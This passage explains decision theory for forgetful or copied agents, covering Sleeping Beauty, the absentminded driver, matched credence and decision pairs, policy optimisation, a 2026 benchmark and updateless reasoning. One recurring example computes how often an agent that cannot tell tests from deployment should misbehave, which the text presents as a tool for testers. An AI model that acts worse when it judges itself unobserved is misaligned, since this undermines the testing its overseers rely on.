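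Draper and Pust replied in 2008 that a halfer who follows EDT is safe, an idea that goes back to a 2002 article by Frank Arntzenius. On waking, such a Beauty assumes that if she buys the ticket, she buys it on both days after Tails, so she calculates ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −5 and declines. A thirder who follows CDT also gets a negative value, ⅓ · 10 − ⅔ · 10, and declines.

A bookmaker can exploit the opposite mismatch in the same way. At every awakening, he offers a bet that wins 10 after Tails and loses 30 after Heads. A thirder who follows EDT calculates an expected gain of ⅔ · 20 − ⅓ · 30 = 3⅓ and accepts. On Sunday she also accepted an even bet that wins 25 after Heads and loses 25 after Tails. After Heads she wins 25 and loses 30, and after Tails she wins 20 and loses 25, so she again loses 5 either way.

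In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved that both matched pairs are immune to such books, in Sleeping Beauty and in variants of it. If W is a possible course of events with prior probability P(W), N_W is the number of awakenings in it and X_W is the net gain from one bet, both pairs accept the bet when

Σ P(W) · N_W · X_W > 0

Both pairs multiply by N_W exactly once. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

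A halfer can therefore keep her credence if she gives up CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position this way, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Other halfers may be unwilling to let a puzzle about belief settle their decision theory. Someone building an agent has less reason to object, since she can install its credence and decision rules together.

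Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a result for CDT with thirding that holds even when Beauty has different information at different awakenings. He calls a problem additive if Beauty's actions affect neither how many awakenings follow nor what she knows at them, and if each action's effect on her total payout does not depend on her other actions. In every additive problem, including the driving assistant's, a thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante payout, but in some additive problems a halfer who follows CDT does not.

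He does not think this proves that the thirder's credence is true. In his Three Awakenings example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it three times. There is no coin toss, and nobody would dispute that she should give 1/3 to each day. But if she follows CDT and assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, Right is better by 100 whichever button that is. She therefore always presses Right and gets 100, when always pressing Left would have given her 200. So correct credences can lead to a poor result. An agent's designer can use the theorem without settling which credence is true.

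### The driver at the intersection

The absentminded driver's payoffs are not additive, because continuing at the first intersection is worth more if he exits at the second. He gets 0 for exiting at the first, 4 for exiting at the second and 1 for continuing past both. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his ex ante expected payoff is 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

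Under GT he gives the first intersection a credence of 1/(1 + p) and the second p/(1 + p), which are 3/5 and 2/5 at p = 2/3. If he follows CDT, exiting is worth

3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5

If he is at the first intersection and continues, he reaches the second, where his policy is worth ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1 = 2. If he is already at the second, continuing brings him 1. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5

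The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to change his probabilities. For any p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal only when p = 2/3, so this is the only policy consistent with CDT and GT.

The calculation is shorter with EDT and GDH. The driver was certain to reach an intersection, so P(I | π) = 1 and his credence in each ending is the same as it was in the bar. The score of continuing with probability p is 4p − 3p², and the best p is again 2/3.

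The same policy scores 8/5 with GT and CDT but 4/3 with GDH, a gap that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern drew attention to in 1997. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey. Once he reaches an exit he would refuse that price, although he knew all along that he would reach one. The GT score is higher because GT counts a journey twice if it reaches both intersections, and those are the journeys with a payoff. An instance can use the CDT score to compare actions, but a builder who wants the instance to report how well things are likely to go should use the GDH score.

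The score is also a misleading guide to which offers to accept. If a driver who follows this policy and reasons by CDT with GT is offered 1.5 at every intersection, he refuses because his score is higher, at 8/5. Accepting at the first intersection would have brought him 1.5, while the policy's expected payoff is only 4/3. A policy can therefore satisfy a matched pair without being the best one.

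The mismatched combinations again go wrong. Suppose the driver has GT credences, reasons by EDT, and holds the credences fixed while he considers continuing with a different probability q, both now and at any intersection still ahead. The score is

[4q − 3q² + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p)

Its slope in q is zero when 4 − 6q − 3p = 0. He is content with his policy when q = p, so 9p = 4 and he continues with probability 4/9. The ex ante value is then 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would get by tossing a fair coin at each intersection. If his credences vary with q, he chooses about 0.53 and the value is about 1.28, which is still below 4/3.

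A driver who combines halving with CDT needs to know how likely each intersection is, and GDH only gives probabilities for whole journeys. One of the measures that Grove and Halpern proposed divides the probability of a journey evenly among its visits to the information set. The first intersection then has credence 1 − p/2 and the second p/2. Exiting is worth 2p, and continuing is worth

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2

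The expected payoffs of exiting and continuing are equal when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1, p ≈ 0.743. The ex ante value at this p is about 1.316, only 0.017 below the maximum. The error is small here because no journey has more than two intersections.

### What an instance can change

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review the replies to their puzzle. They report that papers by Battigalli, by Halpern, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, and by Gilboa start from different assumptions and all arrive at exiting with probability 1/3. They also describe an approach by Barton Lipman that leads to exiting with probability 5/9, the result of the EDT calculation with fixed credences. Their review differs somewhat from the account of Milano and Perea, who write that most papers find the plan made at the bar no longer optimal once the driver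 sees an exit and updates his beliefs. Whether the plan remains optimal depends on what the driver is assumed to control.

Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that an absent-minded driver at an intersection can determine his action only at that intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find this plausible but not compelling. They ask why he should regard a change of action as a one-off event rather than as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They conclude that decision theory and game theory cannot give a sharp answer.

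For a program, the question is partly one of permissions. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine software that computes the driver's probabilities at each intersection and then offers him a choice between carrying out the result and erasing the program, which he would replace with one that always continues with some fixed probability. Suppose he has been following p = 2/3 and gives 3/5 to being at the first intersection. If he switches to continuing with probability 1/3, he expects 1 if he is at the first intersection and 3 if he is at the second:

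3/5 · 1 + 2/5 · 3 = 9/5

The driver calculates that keeping the old program is worth 8/5, less than the replacement, so he switches. But he reasons the same way at the first intersection, which every journey reaches, so he always uses the replacement from the start and gets only 1 on average. An agent that uses CDT with GT avoids this mistake only if it evaluates its current action alone. If it can edit the instructions for later instances and evaluates the edit with the same credences, CDT and GT are no longer a matched pair.

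### Why the pairs work in general

The result for EDT with GDH follows almost immediately. What the agent does inside I cannot affect whether it reaches I, so P(I | π) is the same for every α. The probabilities of the endings that avoid I don't change either. The ex ante value of π_α is therefore a constant plus P(I | π) times the score of α, and raising the score raises the ex ante value. If π is ex ante optimal, no α can score higher than what π already prescribes at I.

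For CDT with GT, imagine raising the probability of action a in I by a tiny amount ε. At each visit the agent then has an extra chance ε of taking a. Two visits on the same path are both affected with a probability of order ε², which is negligible, so it is enough to consider one visit at a time. This gives the slope of the ex ante value:

∂U/∂π(a | I) = Σ P(h | π) · U(π | h, a) = Fr(I | π) · EU(a | π, I)

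Multiplying an action's CDT score by the expected number of visits gives the rate at which the ex ante value rises as the action becomes more likely. At an optimal policy, no small shift of probability between actions can raise that value, so every action the policy uses has the highest score. In the driver's case, the score of continuing minus the score of exiting, multiplied by the expected 1 + p visits, is 4 − 6p, the slope of the ex ante value 4p − 3p².

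The CDT test covers only small shifts and is weaker than the EDT test, which covers arbitrary changes, so a policy can pass the first and fail the second. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for EDT with GDH, and that every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with GT. They credit the result to 2022 work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which stated the matched pairs in general form for games with imperfect recall. They also show that the pairs coincide without absentmindedness, because GT then gives the same credences as GDH, and CDT the same evaluations as EDT. The choice between the pairs therefore matters only if some course of events passes through one information set more than once, as happens with unlabelled copies.

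The CDT argument depends on small shifts, so it requires an agent that can randomise. If the driver's program always gives the same output for the same input, CDT with GT rejects both possible policies. If the policy is to continue, exiting looks better, as it did to the driver who could not randomise. If the policy is to exit, the driver must be at the first intersection, where continuing and then exiting would bring 4. EDT with GDH approves always continuing, which brings 1, over always exiting, which brings 0.

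Aumann, Hart and Perry found the case without randomisation uninteresting, but Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, since a decision maker may not have a random device. For a builder whose agent must be deterministic, perhaps so that she can reproduce its behaviour, EDT with GDH is the safer pair. If the agent can randomise, EDT with GDH has to score randomised choices as well as plain actions, because comparing only the probabilities 0 and 1 would miss an optimum of 2/3. CDT with GT needs only the scores of the plain actions.

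### Credences that belong to their pair

GDH can give odd credences. In Conitzer's *Devastating Example*, the experimenter tosses two fair coins, and Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. She sees one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday, but cannot tell the coins or the days apart. If she wakes and sees Heads, GDH gives her a credence of 1/3 that the two coins match. Her observation rules out only the case of two Tails, GDH gives 1/3 to each of the other three cases, and the coins match in only one of them. Yet on Sunday her credence was 1/2, and seeing one fair coin seems to give her no evidence about whether they match.

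If she had seen Tails, she would also have arrived at 1/3. She knows on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 the next day, and once it is, she knows it will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her what day it is. Conitzer calls such credences untenable. GT gives 1/2 throughout.

Inside its pair, however, the credence does no harm. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can bet that the coins match, winning g if they do and losing l if they don't. Having seen Heads, she reasons by EDT that if both coins landed Heads she makes the bet twice, and in the other two cases only once with this information. The bet is worth

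⅓ · 2g − ⅔ · l = ⅔(g − l)

She accepts whenever g exceeds l, as someone with a credence of 1/2 would. If she kept her credence but used CDT, she would accept only when g > 2l.

A builder who installs GDH should therefore use its credences only within the decision procedure. If a user asks the instance how likely the coins are to match, or another program takes the probability as an input, a figure of 1/3 will be misleading. GT credences are long-run frequencies over visits, so they are easier to share, but recipients still need to know that they refer to visits.

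### Evidence about similar copies

EDT with GDH is safe only if the instance treats its action as evidence about the points in its own information set and no others. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* gives a Dutch book for a case where this condition fails. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can observe only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

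Before the experiment she can buy a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains 22 on the first ticket and loses 24 on the second. If it is not, she loses 20 and then gains 9 twice. Either way, she loses 2 if she buys every ticket.

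The ticket she buys in advance has an expected gain of 1, so she takes it. Now she wakes in a white room. Three cases remain, and halfers and thirders agree on 1/3 for each: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's was black. CDT gives ⅔ · 9 − ⅓ · 24 = −2, and she declines. If she follows EDT, she may well think that the colour of the paint makes no difference to her choices, so that buying here means buying in a black room too. She then calculates

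⅔ · 18 − ⅓ · 24 = 4

and buys the ticket. By symmetry she buys it in a black room as well, and her loss is certain.

She mistakenly counts purchases in black rooms only when they are profitable. Buying in a black room loses 24 only when a black room on Monday is followed by a grey one on Tuesday, and she has ruled out that case because she is in a white room. In the usual Sleeping Beauty problem, the halfer's low credence in Tails offsets the double counting in the EDT evaluation. Here each remaining case contains exactly one white room, so the halfer's credence is no lower than the thirder's and does not offset the extra purchase.

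The EDT formula with π_α avoids the loss because it changes the policy only in I. If Beauty keeps her behaviour in black rooms fixed while she considers the white one, she calculates −2, as she would under CDT. Conitzer finds this remedy very unappealing as an account of evidence. He writes that if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference. He argues that the Dutch book counts heavily against EDT.

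A builder can impose the restriction as a rule of calculation, whether or not it is good epistemology, but it is hard to make sure that the agent follows it. Two forks with different labels, or two sessions that differ only in a timestamp, are in different information sets, and an agent that reasons informally about "agents like me" will probably fail to distinguish them. The same problem can arise without memory loss. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two who share a bank account and cannot communicate, one for white rooms and one for black. If each assumes that the other decides as she does, they lose in the same way.

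The agent could instead compute its credence over the same set of points as its evaluation. If Beauty wants one choice to cover both white and black rooms, she should also form her credence without using the colour she sees. Each of the four colour combinations then has probability 1/4. Buying the ticket in every white or black room is worth ½ · 18 − ½ · 24 = −3, so she declines.

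## Choosing the whole policy directly

A matched pair accepts the best policy, but it may also accept much worse ones. The builder can instead search for the best policy directly. She writes a formula for the ex ante value of any policy, finds the policy that maximises it and ships that policy as a table of action probabilities for each information set. An instance needs to know only which information set it is in to look up the probabilities and draw an action. It never estimates which copy it is or how many others are running, so the builder doesn't have to choose between halfer and thirder credences.

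Each instance has to make its own random draw. A fork that inherits the saved state of a random-number generator will repeat its twin's draws. For the absentminded driver, this would be like tossing a single coin in the bar and using the result at both exits, which gives an expected payoff of at most 1 instead of 4/3.

### The value as a polynomial

The probabilities of chance events and the utilities of endings are fixed, so the ex ante value depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to actions. Each ending contributes a constant times a product of these action probabilities, so the sum over all endings is a polynomial in them. Its degree is at most the largest number of choices on any path.

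The driver's polynomial is 4p − 3p². A testing example in Tewolde and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark paper gives a slightly longer one. In deployment, an agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. Before deployment, the tester may simulate it up to twice, each time with probability 4/5. If it acts badly in a simulation, the tester never deploys it and it gets 0.

The agent can't tell a simulation from deployment, so it has one information set. If it acts well with probability g, it reaches deployment with probability 0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g², where it expects 10 − 9g. Multiplying the two gives

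U(g) = 2 − 0.2g + 4.96g² − 5.76g³

This is largest at g ≈ 0.55, where it is about 2.43, compared with 2 for always misbehaving and 1 for always behaving well. The calculation uses the agent's own utility, so a tester can use it to predict how often an agent with these preferences would misbehave. A builder designing an agent would use her own utility instead.

### Where each pair gets stuck

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues use a small game to show how the matched pairs can settle on a policy that is not the best one. The agent has two information sets. In one it chooses between L, C and R, and in the other between X and Y. If it plays L at the start, it comes back to the same set without knowing that it has been there before. It gets 5 for playing L, then R, then X, and 1 for playing R at the start and then Y. Every other course of events brings 0. If each letter also stands for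 the probability of that action, the ex ante value is

U = 5·L·R·X + R·Y

If the agent always plays X, the value is 5·L·R, which reaches its maximum of 5/4 when L and R are both 1/2. If it always plays Y, the value is R, which is at most 1. For any given L and R, the value of mixing X and Y lies between the values of X and Y alone, so the best policy is to mix L and R evenly and then play X.

Suppose the policy is to play C and X, which is worth 0. An agent that uses CDT with GT considers changing only its present action. If it plays L once, it returns to the same set, where the policy plays C, and it gets 0. If it plays R once, it moves to the other set, where the policy plays X, and it also gets 0. No single change brings a gain, so the agent has no reason to depart from the policy. An agent that uses EDT with GDH assumes that it makes the same change on every visit. Playing L and R with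 equal probability on each visit is worth 5/4, so it departs from the policy. It has to evaluate randomised choices to find this gain, since always playing L and always playing R are both worth 0.

EDT with GDH gets stuck at R and Y, which is worth 1. While the agent plays Y, the value equals R, which is already 1. While it plays R at the start, switching to X would give 0. The agent can reach 5/4 only by changing its actions in both sets at once, but EDT with GDH changes one set at a time. CDT with GT gets stuck here too.

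The optimal policies are therefore only some of the equilibria for EDT with GDH, and those are only some of the equilibria for CDT with GT. The policy "R and Y" is an equilibrium for EDT with GDH but is not optimal. The policy "C and X" is an equilibrium for CDT with GT but not for EDT with GDH.

The loss can be arbitrarily large, even without absentmindedness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example that translates easily into software. Suppose one session of an agent writes a file in an old or a new format, and a later session, which has no record of that choice, must choose a format for reading it. The payoff is 2 if both sessions use the new format, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. If the policy uses the old format in both sessions, neither session can gain by switching alone, even if the payoff for both using the new format is a million. This holds for both pairs of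 credence and decision rules, since they coincide when no course of events visits an information set twice.

When an agent has only one information set, its choice there is its whole policy. An EDT agent that scores every randomised choice therefore compares whole policies, and its equilibria are exactly the optimal policies. So for a fleet whose copies all receive the same input, EDT with GDH can do as well as a builder who optimises in advance. It can fall short when the agent has several information sets whose actions need to be coordinated.

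In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) agree with Aumann, Hart and Perry that a forgetful player controls only her present action. They accept that their equilibria may be less relevant where a player has more control. A builder who writes an agent's whole policy before deployment has much more control, so these equilibria may be less relevant to the builder's choice.

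### Why gradient ascent can stop at the same policies

The usual way to maximise a large polynomial is gradient ascent. It starts from some policy, computes how fast the value rises with the probability of each action, shifts the probabilities a little in the direction of steepest increase and repeats. It stops when no small shift gives a first-order gain. In each information set, the value then rises equally fast with the probability of every action in use, and no faster with that of any other action. Such policies are called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points.

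Within an information set, an action's slope is proportional to its score under CDT with GT, so the action with the highest slope also has the highest score. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the equilibria for CDT with GT are exactly the KKT points of the ex ante value.

At C and X, all the slopes in the L, C, R set are zero. If the agent shifts a small probability ε from C to an even mix of L and R, the value rises by 5ε²/4, which is too small to affect the slope. Gradient ascent that starts exactly there never moves. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because the method climbs away when it starts at almost any nearby policy.

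Gradient ascent can get stuck at R and Y. The probability of X rises relative to Y only if L is above 1/5, since 5·L·R must exceed R. The probability of L rises relative to R only if 5X(R − L) exceeds 1 − X, which is impossible when X is below 1/6. So if the agent never plays C and starts with L below 1/5 and X below 1/6, gradient ascent converges to R and Y, which has a value of 1. If it starts with equal probabilities for all actions, small steps lead to the optimum of 5/4.

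Gradient ascent can also trap the agent under test in a bad policy. The slope of the agent's value at g = 0 is −0.2, so a little good behaviour makes it worse off, because it gives up some of the 10 in deployment and rarely gets through both simulations. If gradient ascent starts with g below about 0.02, it ends with an agent that always misbehaves and gets 2. The slope is also zero at g ≈ 0.02, a shallow minimum. CDT with GT permits that policy too, although every nearby policy is better.

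### How hard the search is

For an agent with perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. If the agent can forget, the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case efficiently could also be used to solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known efficient solution.

The proof in the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues can be pictured with a fleet of copies and a list of logical rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". One rule is picked at random, and three copies are each asked about one of its statements, such as whether A is true. No copy knows which rule was picked or what the others have answered. The fleet scores 1 if at least one answer satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. A policy has an expected score of 1 only if it contains a single set of answers that satisfies every rule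 on the list. Deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so deciding whether a policy with an expected score of 1 exists is at least as hard.

Accepting an approximate answer does not help much. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that the problem stays NP-hard even when the method may be wrong by any fixed amount below 1/8 of the payoff range. The 1/8 arises in the logic example because copies that answer by tossing coins satisfy a rule about three different statements with probability 7/8. In the worst case, no efficient method can reliably tell a fully satisfiable list of rules from one where no set of answers does much better than coin tosses.

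Finding the best policy is hard even for an agent with a single information set that it visits twice, if the number of actions can grow. If the total number of actions is small, the search is manageable however often the agent returns to the same set. For a fleet that must choose between two actions on the same input, the only variable is the probability of choosing the first action, and the builder can plot expected payoff against it.

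Finding an equilibrium is easier than finding the optimum. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that a computer can efficiently find an equilibrium for CDT with GT to moderate precision. At very high precision, the problem is as hard as locating a stopping point of gradient descent to many decimal places, which researchers believe has no efficient solution in general. For EDT with GDH, a computer can efficiently find an equilibrium to moderate precision if there is a fixed limit on the number of actions in each set. It does this by repeatedly finding the best randomised choice for one set while the others stay fixed. Without such a limit, there is almost certainly no efficient method.

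Equilibria for CDT with GT are also easier to check, because the score of a randomised choice is a weighted average of the scores of the plain actions. For EDT with GDH, an agent that revisits a set has to search for the maximum of a polynomial, and nobody knows an easy general test. The paper asks whether CDT is therefore better suited to agents with limited computing power.

The advantage is limited because the efficient method is guaranteed to find only some equilibrium, which may be as poor as C and X. Deciding whether any equilibrium for CDT with GT reaches a given value is again NP-hard. A builder can do most of the computing once, before deployment, whereas an instance may have to decide within milliseconds. Computational limits therefore favor searching in advance, even if the search is imperfect.

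### The 2026 benchmark

These results concern the worst case, and the problems builders face may be easier. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a benchmark of 61 problems, with trees ranging from 86 points to 23 million. Twenty are simulation problems like the one above, extended to several scenarios and rounds of deployment. A self-driving car, for instance, might be tested in the city, on the highway and off-road.

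In the 23 detection problems, the agent looks for hidden groups of suitable candidates in a network. It remembers the suitable candidates it has found but forgets the unsuitable ones it has checked. The remaining 18 problems are random trees with random payoffs between 0 and 1.

The researchers compared eight methods. Gurobi, a commercial solver, stops only when it has proved that no policy is better by more than a tiny tolerance. The other seven methods look for KKT points. Three of the seven are versions of gradient ascent: a plain version, an "optimistic" version that uses the latest slopes as a prediction of the next ones, and AMSGrad, which adapts the step size for each action.

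The other four are versions of regret matching, a game theory method that was important in strong poker programs. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much that action's slope has exceeded the average slope for the current mixture. It then plays the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The RM+ version resets any negative total to zero after each step. Regret matching needs no step size. The "predictive" versions use the same guess about the next slopes as optimistic gradient ascent.

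Each of the seven methods ran from 12 random starting policies, and the researchers report the median. A run counted as converged if it came within one millionth of satisfying the KKT conditions within 6,000 steps and four hours, or twelve hours for three of the largest detection problems.

| Method | Converged (% of 61 problems) | Reached the best value any method found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
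| Gradient ascent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| RM+ | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Predictive RM | 78.7 | 73.8 |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3 | 70.5 |

AMSGrad converged on 60 of the 61 problems, but the researchers tried 27 settings for each problem and reported the one that came closest to a KKT point. They also gave plain and optimistic gradient ascent the best of four step sizes. The regret-matching methods were not tuned this way and still found the best value more often. The second column matters more to a builder, because convergence only means that the method found a policy consistent with CDT with GT.

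Gurobi finished only 17 problems, none with more than about 100,000 points in the simulation family or about 20,000 in the other two. On a simulation problem with 66,000 points, it took an hour and a half, while RM+ found a policy of the same value in four seconds.

On every simulation and detection problem that Gurobi finished, the fast methods also found an optimal policy. They did less well on the random trees. On one with 7,000 points, they stopped at about 0.5, while Gurobi proved after 25 minutes that the optimum was 0.53. On another, with about 12,000 points, gradient ascent stopped within seconds at 0.97, while Gurobi took more than an hour to prove that the optimum was 1.00. The optimum is unknown for the 44 problems that Gurobi did not finish, so "best value" in the table means only the best among eight methods.

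Most of these shortfalls are small, and a builder would keep the best of her 12 runs instead of the median. But a fast method can also end at a very bad policy. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of examples with one variable x between 0 and 1 and the value

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)² / ε

At x = 0 the value is ε, and at x = 1 it is (1 − ε)²/ε. Between 0 and the k-th root of ε the value falls as x rises, so a method that starts in this range moves to 0 and stays there. If ε = 0.01 and k = 100, a random start falls in this range about 95% of the time and leads to a value of 0.01, whereas x = 1 gives 98. Even with twelve random starts, the probability that all of them fail is more than half.

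The polynomial in this example has degree 200, so some course of events must pass through the information set 200 times. That many passes would be extreme for a driver but ordinary for a fleet. The builder could have avoided the mistake by also evaluating the deterministic policies, which include x = 1.

Using more than one method also helps. If the value is 16x²(1 − x)², regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the value and the slope are both zero, and it stays there. Gradient ascent that starts near the middle finds the maximum value of 1 at x = 1/2. In another of the paper's examples, gradient ascent settles on a poor policy in the middle, while regret matching jumps to the best one.

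The builder can't write out the tree for a language model, whose information sets include every transcript it might see, but training by reward can approximate a policy search. The trainer lets the model act many times, scores the results and adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. If the reward covers a whole course of events and the trainer credits it to every action taken, the average adjustment follows the slope of the ex ante value, including the effect of choosing the same way on several visits. If the trainer rewards each call only for its own immediate result, the training doesn't favour actions that leave later calls in a good position. In either case, training may stop at a policy that only a coordinated change could improve. Training also covers only the situations the trainer samples, and an adjustment for one transcript alters behaviour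 on others. Tewolde and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a promising way to reach problems too large for their methods, but did not test it.

### Opponents who adapt to the policy

So far the world has not responded to the builder's choice. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman to the absentminded driver's highway. The driver, now a fugitive, escapes if she leaves at the first exit while the policeman is waiting on the highway, or if she drives past both exits while he is waiting at the first. A camera at the second exit always catches her. If she continues with probability p at each intersection and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

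p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For any fixed q this curve bends upwards, so her best reply is always to exit or always to continue. But the policeman would then know where to wait, and she would want to switch, so no pair of policies is stable when she can revise her whole policy. If she controls only her present action, there is an equilibrium at p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45, in which she escapes with probability 0.38. She has no reason to change her present action there, even though her policy is the worst she could use against that policeman. She could escape with probability 0.55 by always leaving at the first exit.

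A builder who has to fix the driver's policy before the policeman chooses can still optimise. If the policeman learns p, he will choose the place where the driver is less likely to escape, so p should maximise the smaller of p² and 1 − p. This gives the same p ≈ 0.62 and an escape probability of 0.38. Conitzer observes that game-theoretic security systems work this way, computing a randomised strategy to commit to instead of an equilibrium.

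The builder can do better by tossing a coin once before deployment. She ships "always exit" after Heads and "always continue" after Tails, and keeps the result secret. The driver now escapes half the time, wherever the policeman waits. Such a toss never helps in a fixed world, because the average value of two policies can't exceed the value of the better one. It helps against an opponent only while the result stays secret. If a thousand copies carry the same instruction, someone who watches one of them knows what the others will do.

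### Whether to keep beliefs and decisions apart

In Conitzer's view, keeping belief and decision separate is worthwhile in complex environments because of the tools it makes available, and a builder who ships only a policy gives up those tools. For example, suppose the driving assistant observes five features of the situation at each call, such as speed and rain, and each has ten possible levels. A table of instructions needs an entry for each of the 100,000 combinations. If the features are independent once the assistant knows whether the driver is careful, a probability model needs only 91 numbers: nine for each feature and type of driver, and one for the share of careful drivers. The assistant can use these to compute its credence at each call, then weigh the consequences of each instruction it could give.

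Separate beliefs also remain usable when the maker's aims change. In the version without extra features, an assistant that uses CDT with GT intervenes firmly if the harm to a careful driver is below 6. If the maker raises her estimate of that harm from 5 to 8, the assistant keeps the same credence, redoes one line of arithmetic and switches to gentle interventions. A maker who ships only a table has to optimise again and replace the table in every car. She could make the table depend on the harm as well, but that would make it even larger.

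The saving depends on the fact that the effects of the assistant's calls add up. Conitzer's theorem on additive problems therefore implies that the builder does no worse by letting each instance work out its own action with CDT and GT. The assistant's GT credence is also the same whatever policy it follows, because its actions don't change how often drivers need it.

The absentminded driver has neither advantage. His credence of 3/5 in being at the first intersection comes from the policy of continuing with probability 2/3, so he has to know his policy before he can calculate the credence. If he knows that the policy is the best one, he can follow it without using the credence. Otherwise, he has to search for a policy that he would still choose given the credences it produces. In a problem with several information sets, this search can end at a poor equilibrium such as R and Y.

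Conitzer's argument also relies on tools that need further work. He expects existing methods for probabilistic reasoning to carry over to self-locating beliefs once researchers extend the standard representations of uncertainty, such as Bayesian networks, and the algorithms that use them.

A builder can combine the approaches. She can directly optimise the few choices where copies help or hinder one another, such as how often to experiment on users or whether to misbehave in what may be a test, and fix the resulting probabilities in the shipped program. The instances can calculate the choices whose effects add up across copies. A probability model may be worth shipping even when a table determines every action, because a car owner or safety auditor may ask how likely it is that the driver is careless, and a table of actions doesn't contain the answer.

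## Updateless reasoning by the agent itself

A table of action probabilities covers only the situations its builder listed in advance. The builder can instead give the agent the method she would have used to fill in the table, and let each instance work out the entry it needs. Wei Dai described such a method, which became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

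Dai imagines an AI that can read its own source code S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output Y. The AI treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, perhaps many times. For each possible Y, it works out how that program would run if S returned Y every time it received X, and it picks the Y with the best result. If it is unsure which program describes the world, it weights the candidates by their prior probabilities. At an information set I, the agent therefore chooses the action a that maximises

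E[u | π(I) = a]

The expectation uses the prior, and π(I) = a means the agent's policy prescribes a at I. Copies with identical memories and inputs are calls to S with the same X, so one calculation covers them all, and no instance has to estimate which call it is.

The agent never conditions the prior on X, but in ordinary cases it acts as if it had. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the next ball is red. It gets a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. After one red ball its best answer is 4/9, the same as for someone who had updated on the draw. Its answer after a red ball has no effect on its score in the cases where the first ball was white, so those cases don't affect which answer is best, even though the AI never sets their probability to zero.

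Updating makes a difference when the agent's behaviour in one situation affects what it gets in another. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After Heads, it asks the agent for some money. After Tails, it gives the agent a larger sum if the agent would have paid after Heads. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets the two sums at $10 and $100. An agent that has seen Heads and updated on it can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. An updateless agent compares the expected values of the policies before the toss. Paying is worth ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays.

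### Who computes the policy, and when

In direct policy optimisation, the builder computes the policy once, before deployment, from her own prior and utility function. An updateless agent computes it when it has to act, from the prior and utility function in its program. If these are the builder's own and both calculations are exact, the two methods find equally good policies. The policies can differ in quality if the builder installs a different prior or the agent has to approximate.

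They can also differ over what the agent's choice is supposed to influence. In the comments under his post, Dai considers two people who each design an AI. At the end of a series of tests, the AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Dai doesn't think two people would be irrational to defect in such a game, and if these two would defect, they should want their AIs to defect too. But an AI that counts on its similarity to the other AI may cooperate.

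He suggests the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which avoids writing in an exception. When the AI receives input X, it asks what its creator would have entered for X in a giant lookup table of the best output for every input, if she had had the time and computing power to write one. Another commenter objected that people can apply their preferences but can't write them all down, so the AI has no explicit standard for filling in the table. This objection matters less for an agent with a narrow task, such as a driving assistant, than for one that is supposed to act on everything its creator cares about.

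### One action or the whole map

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input it has received. In 2010 he found a case where this fails. An agent learns that someone has copied it and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

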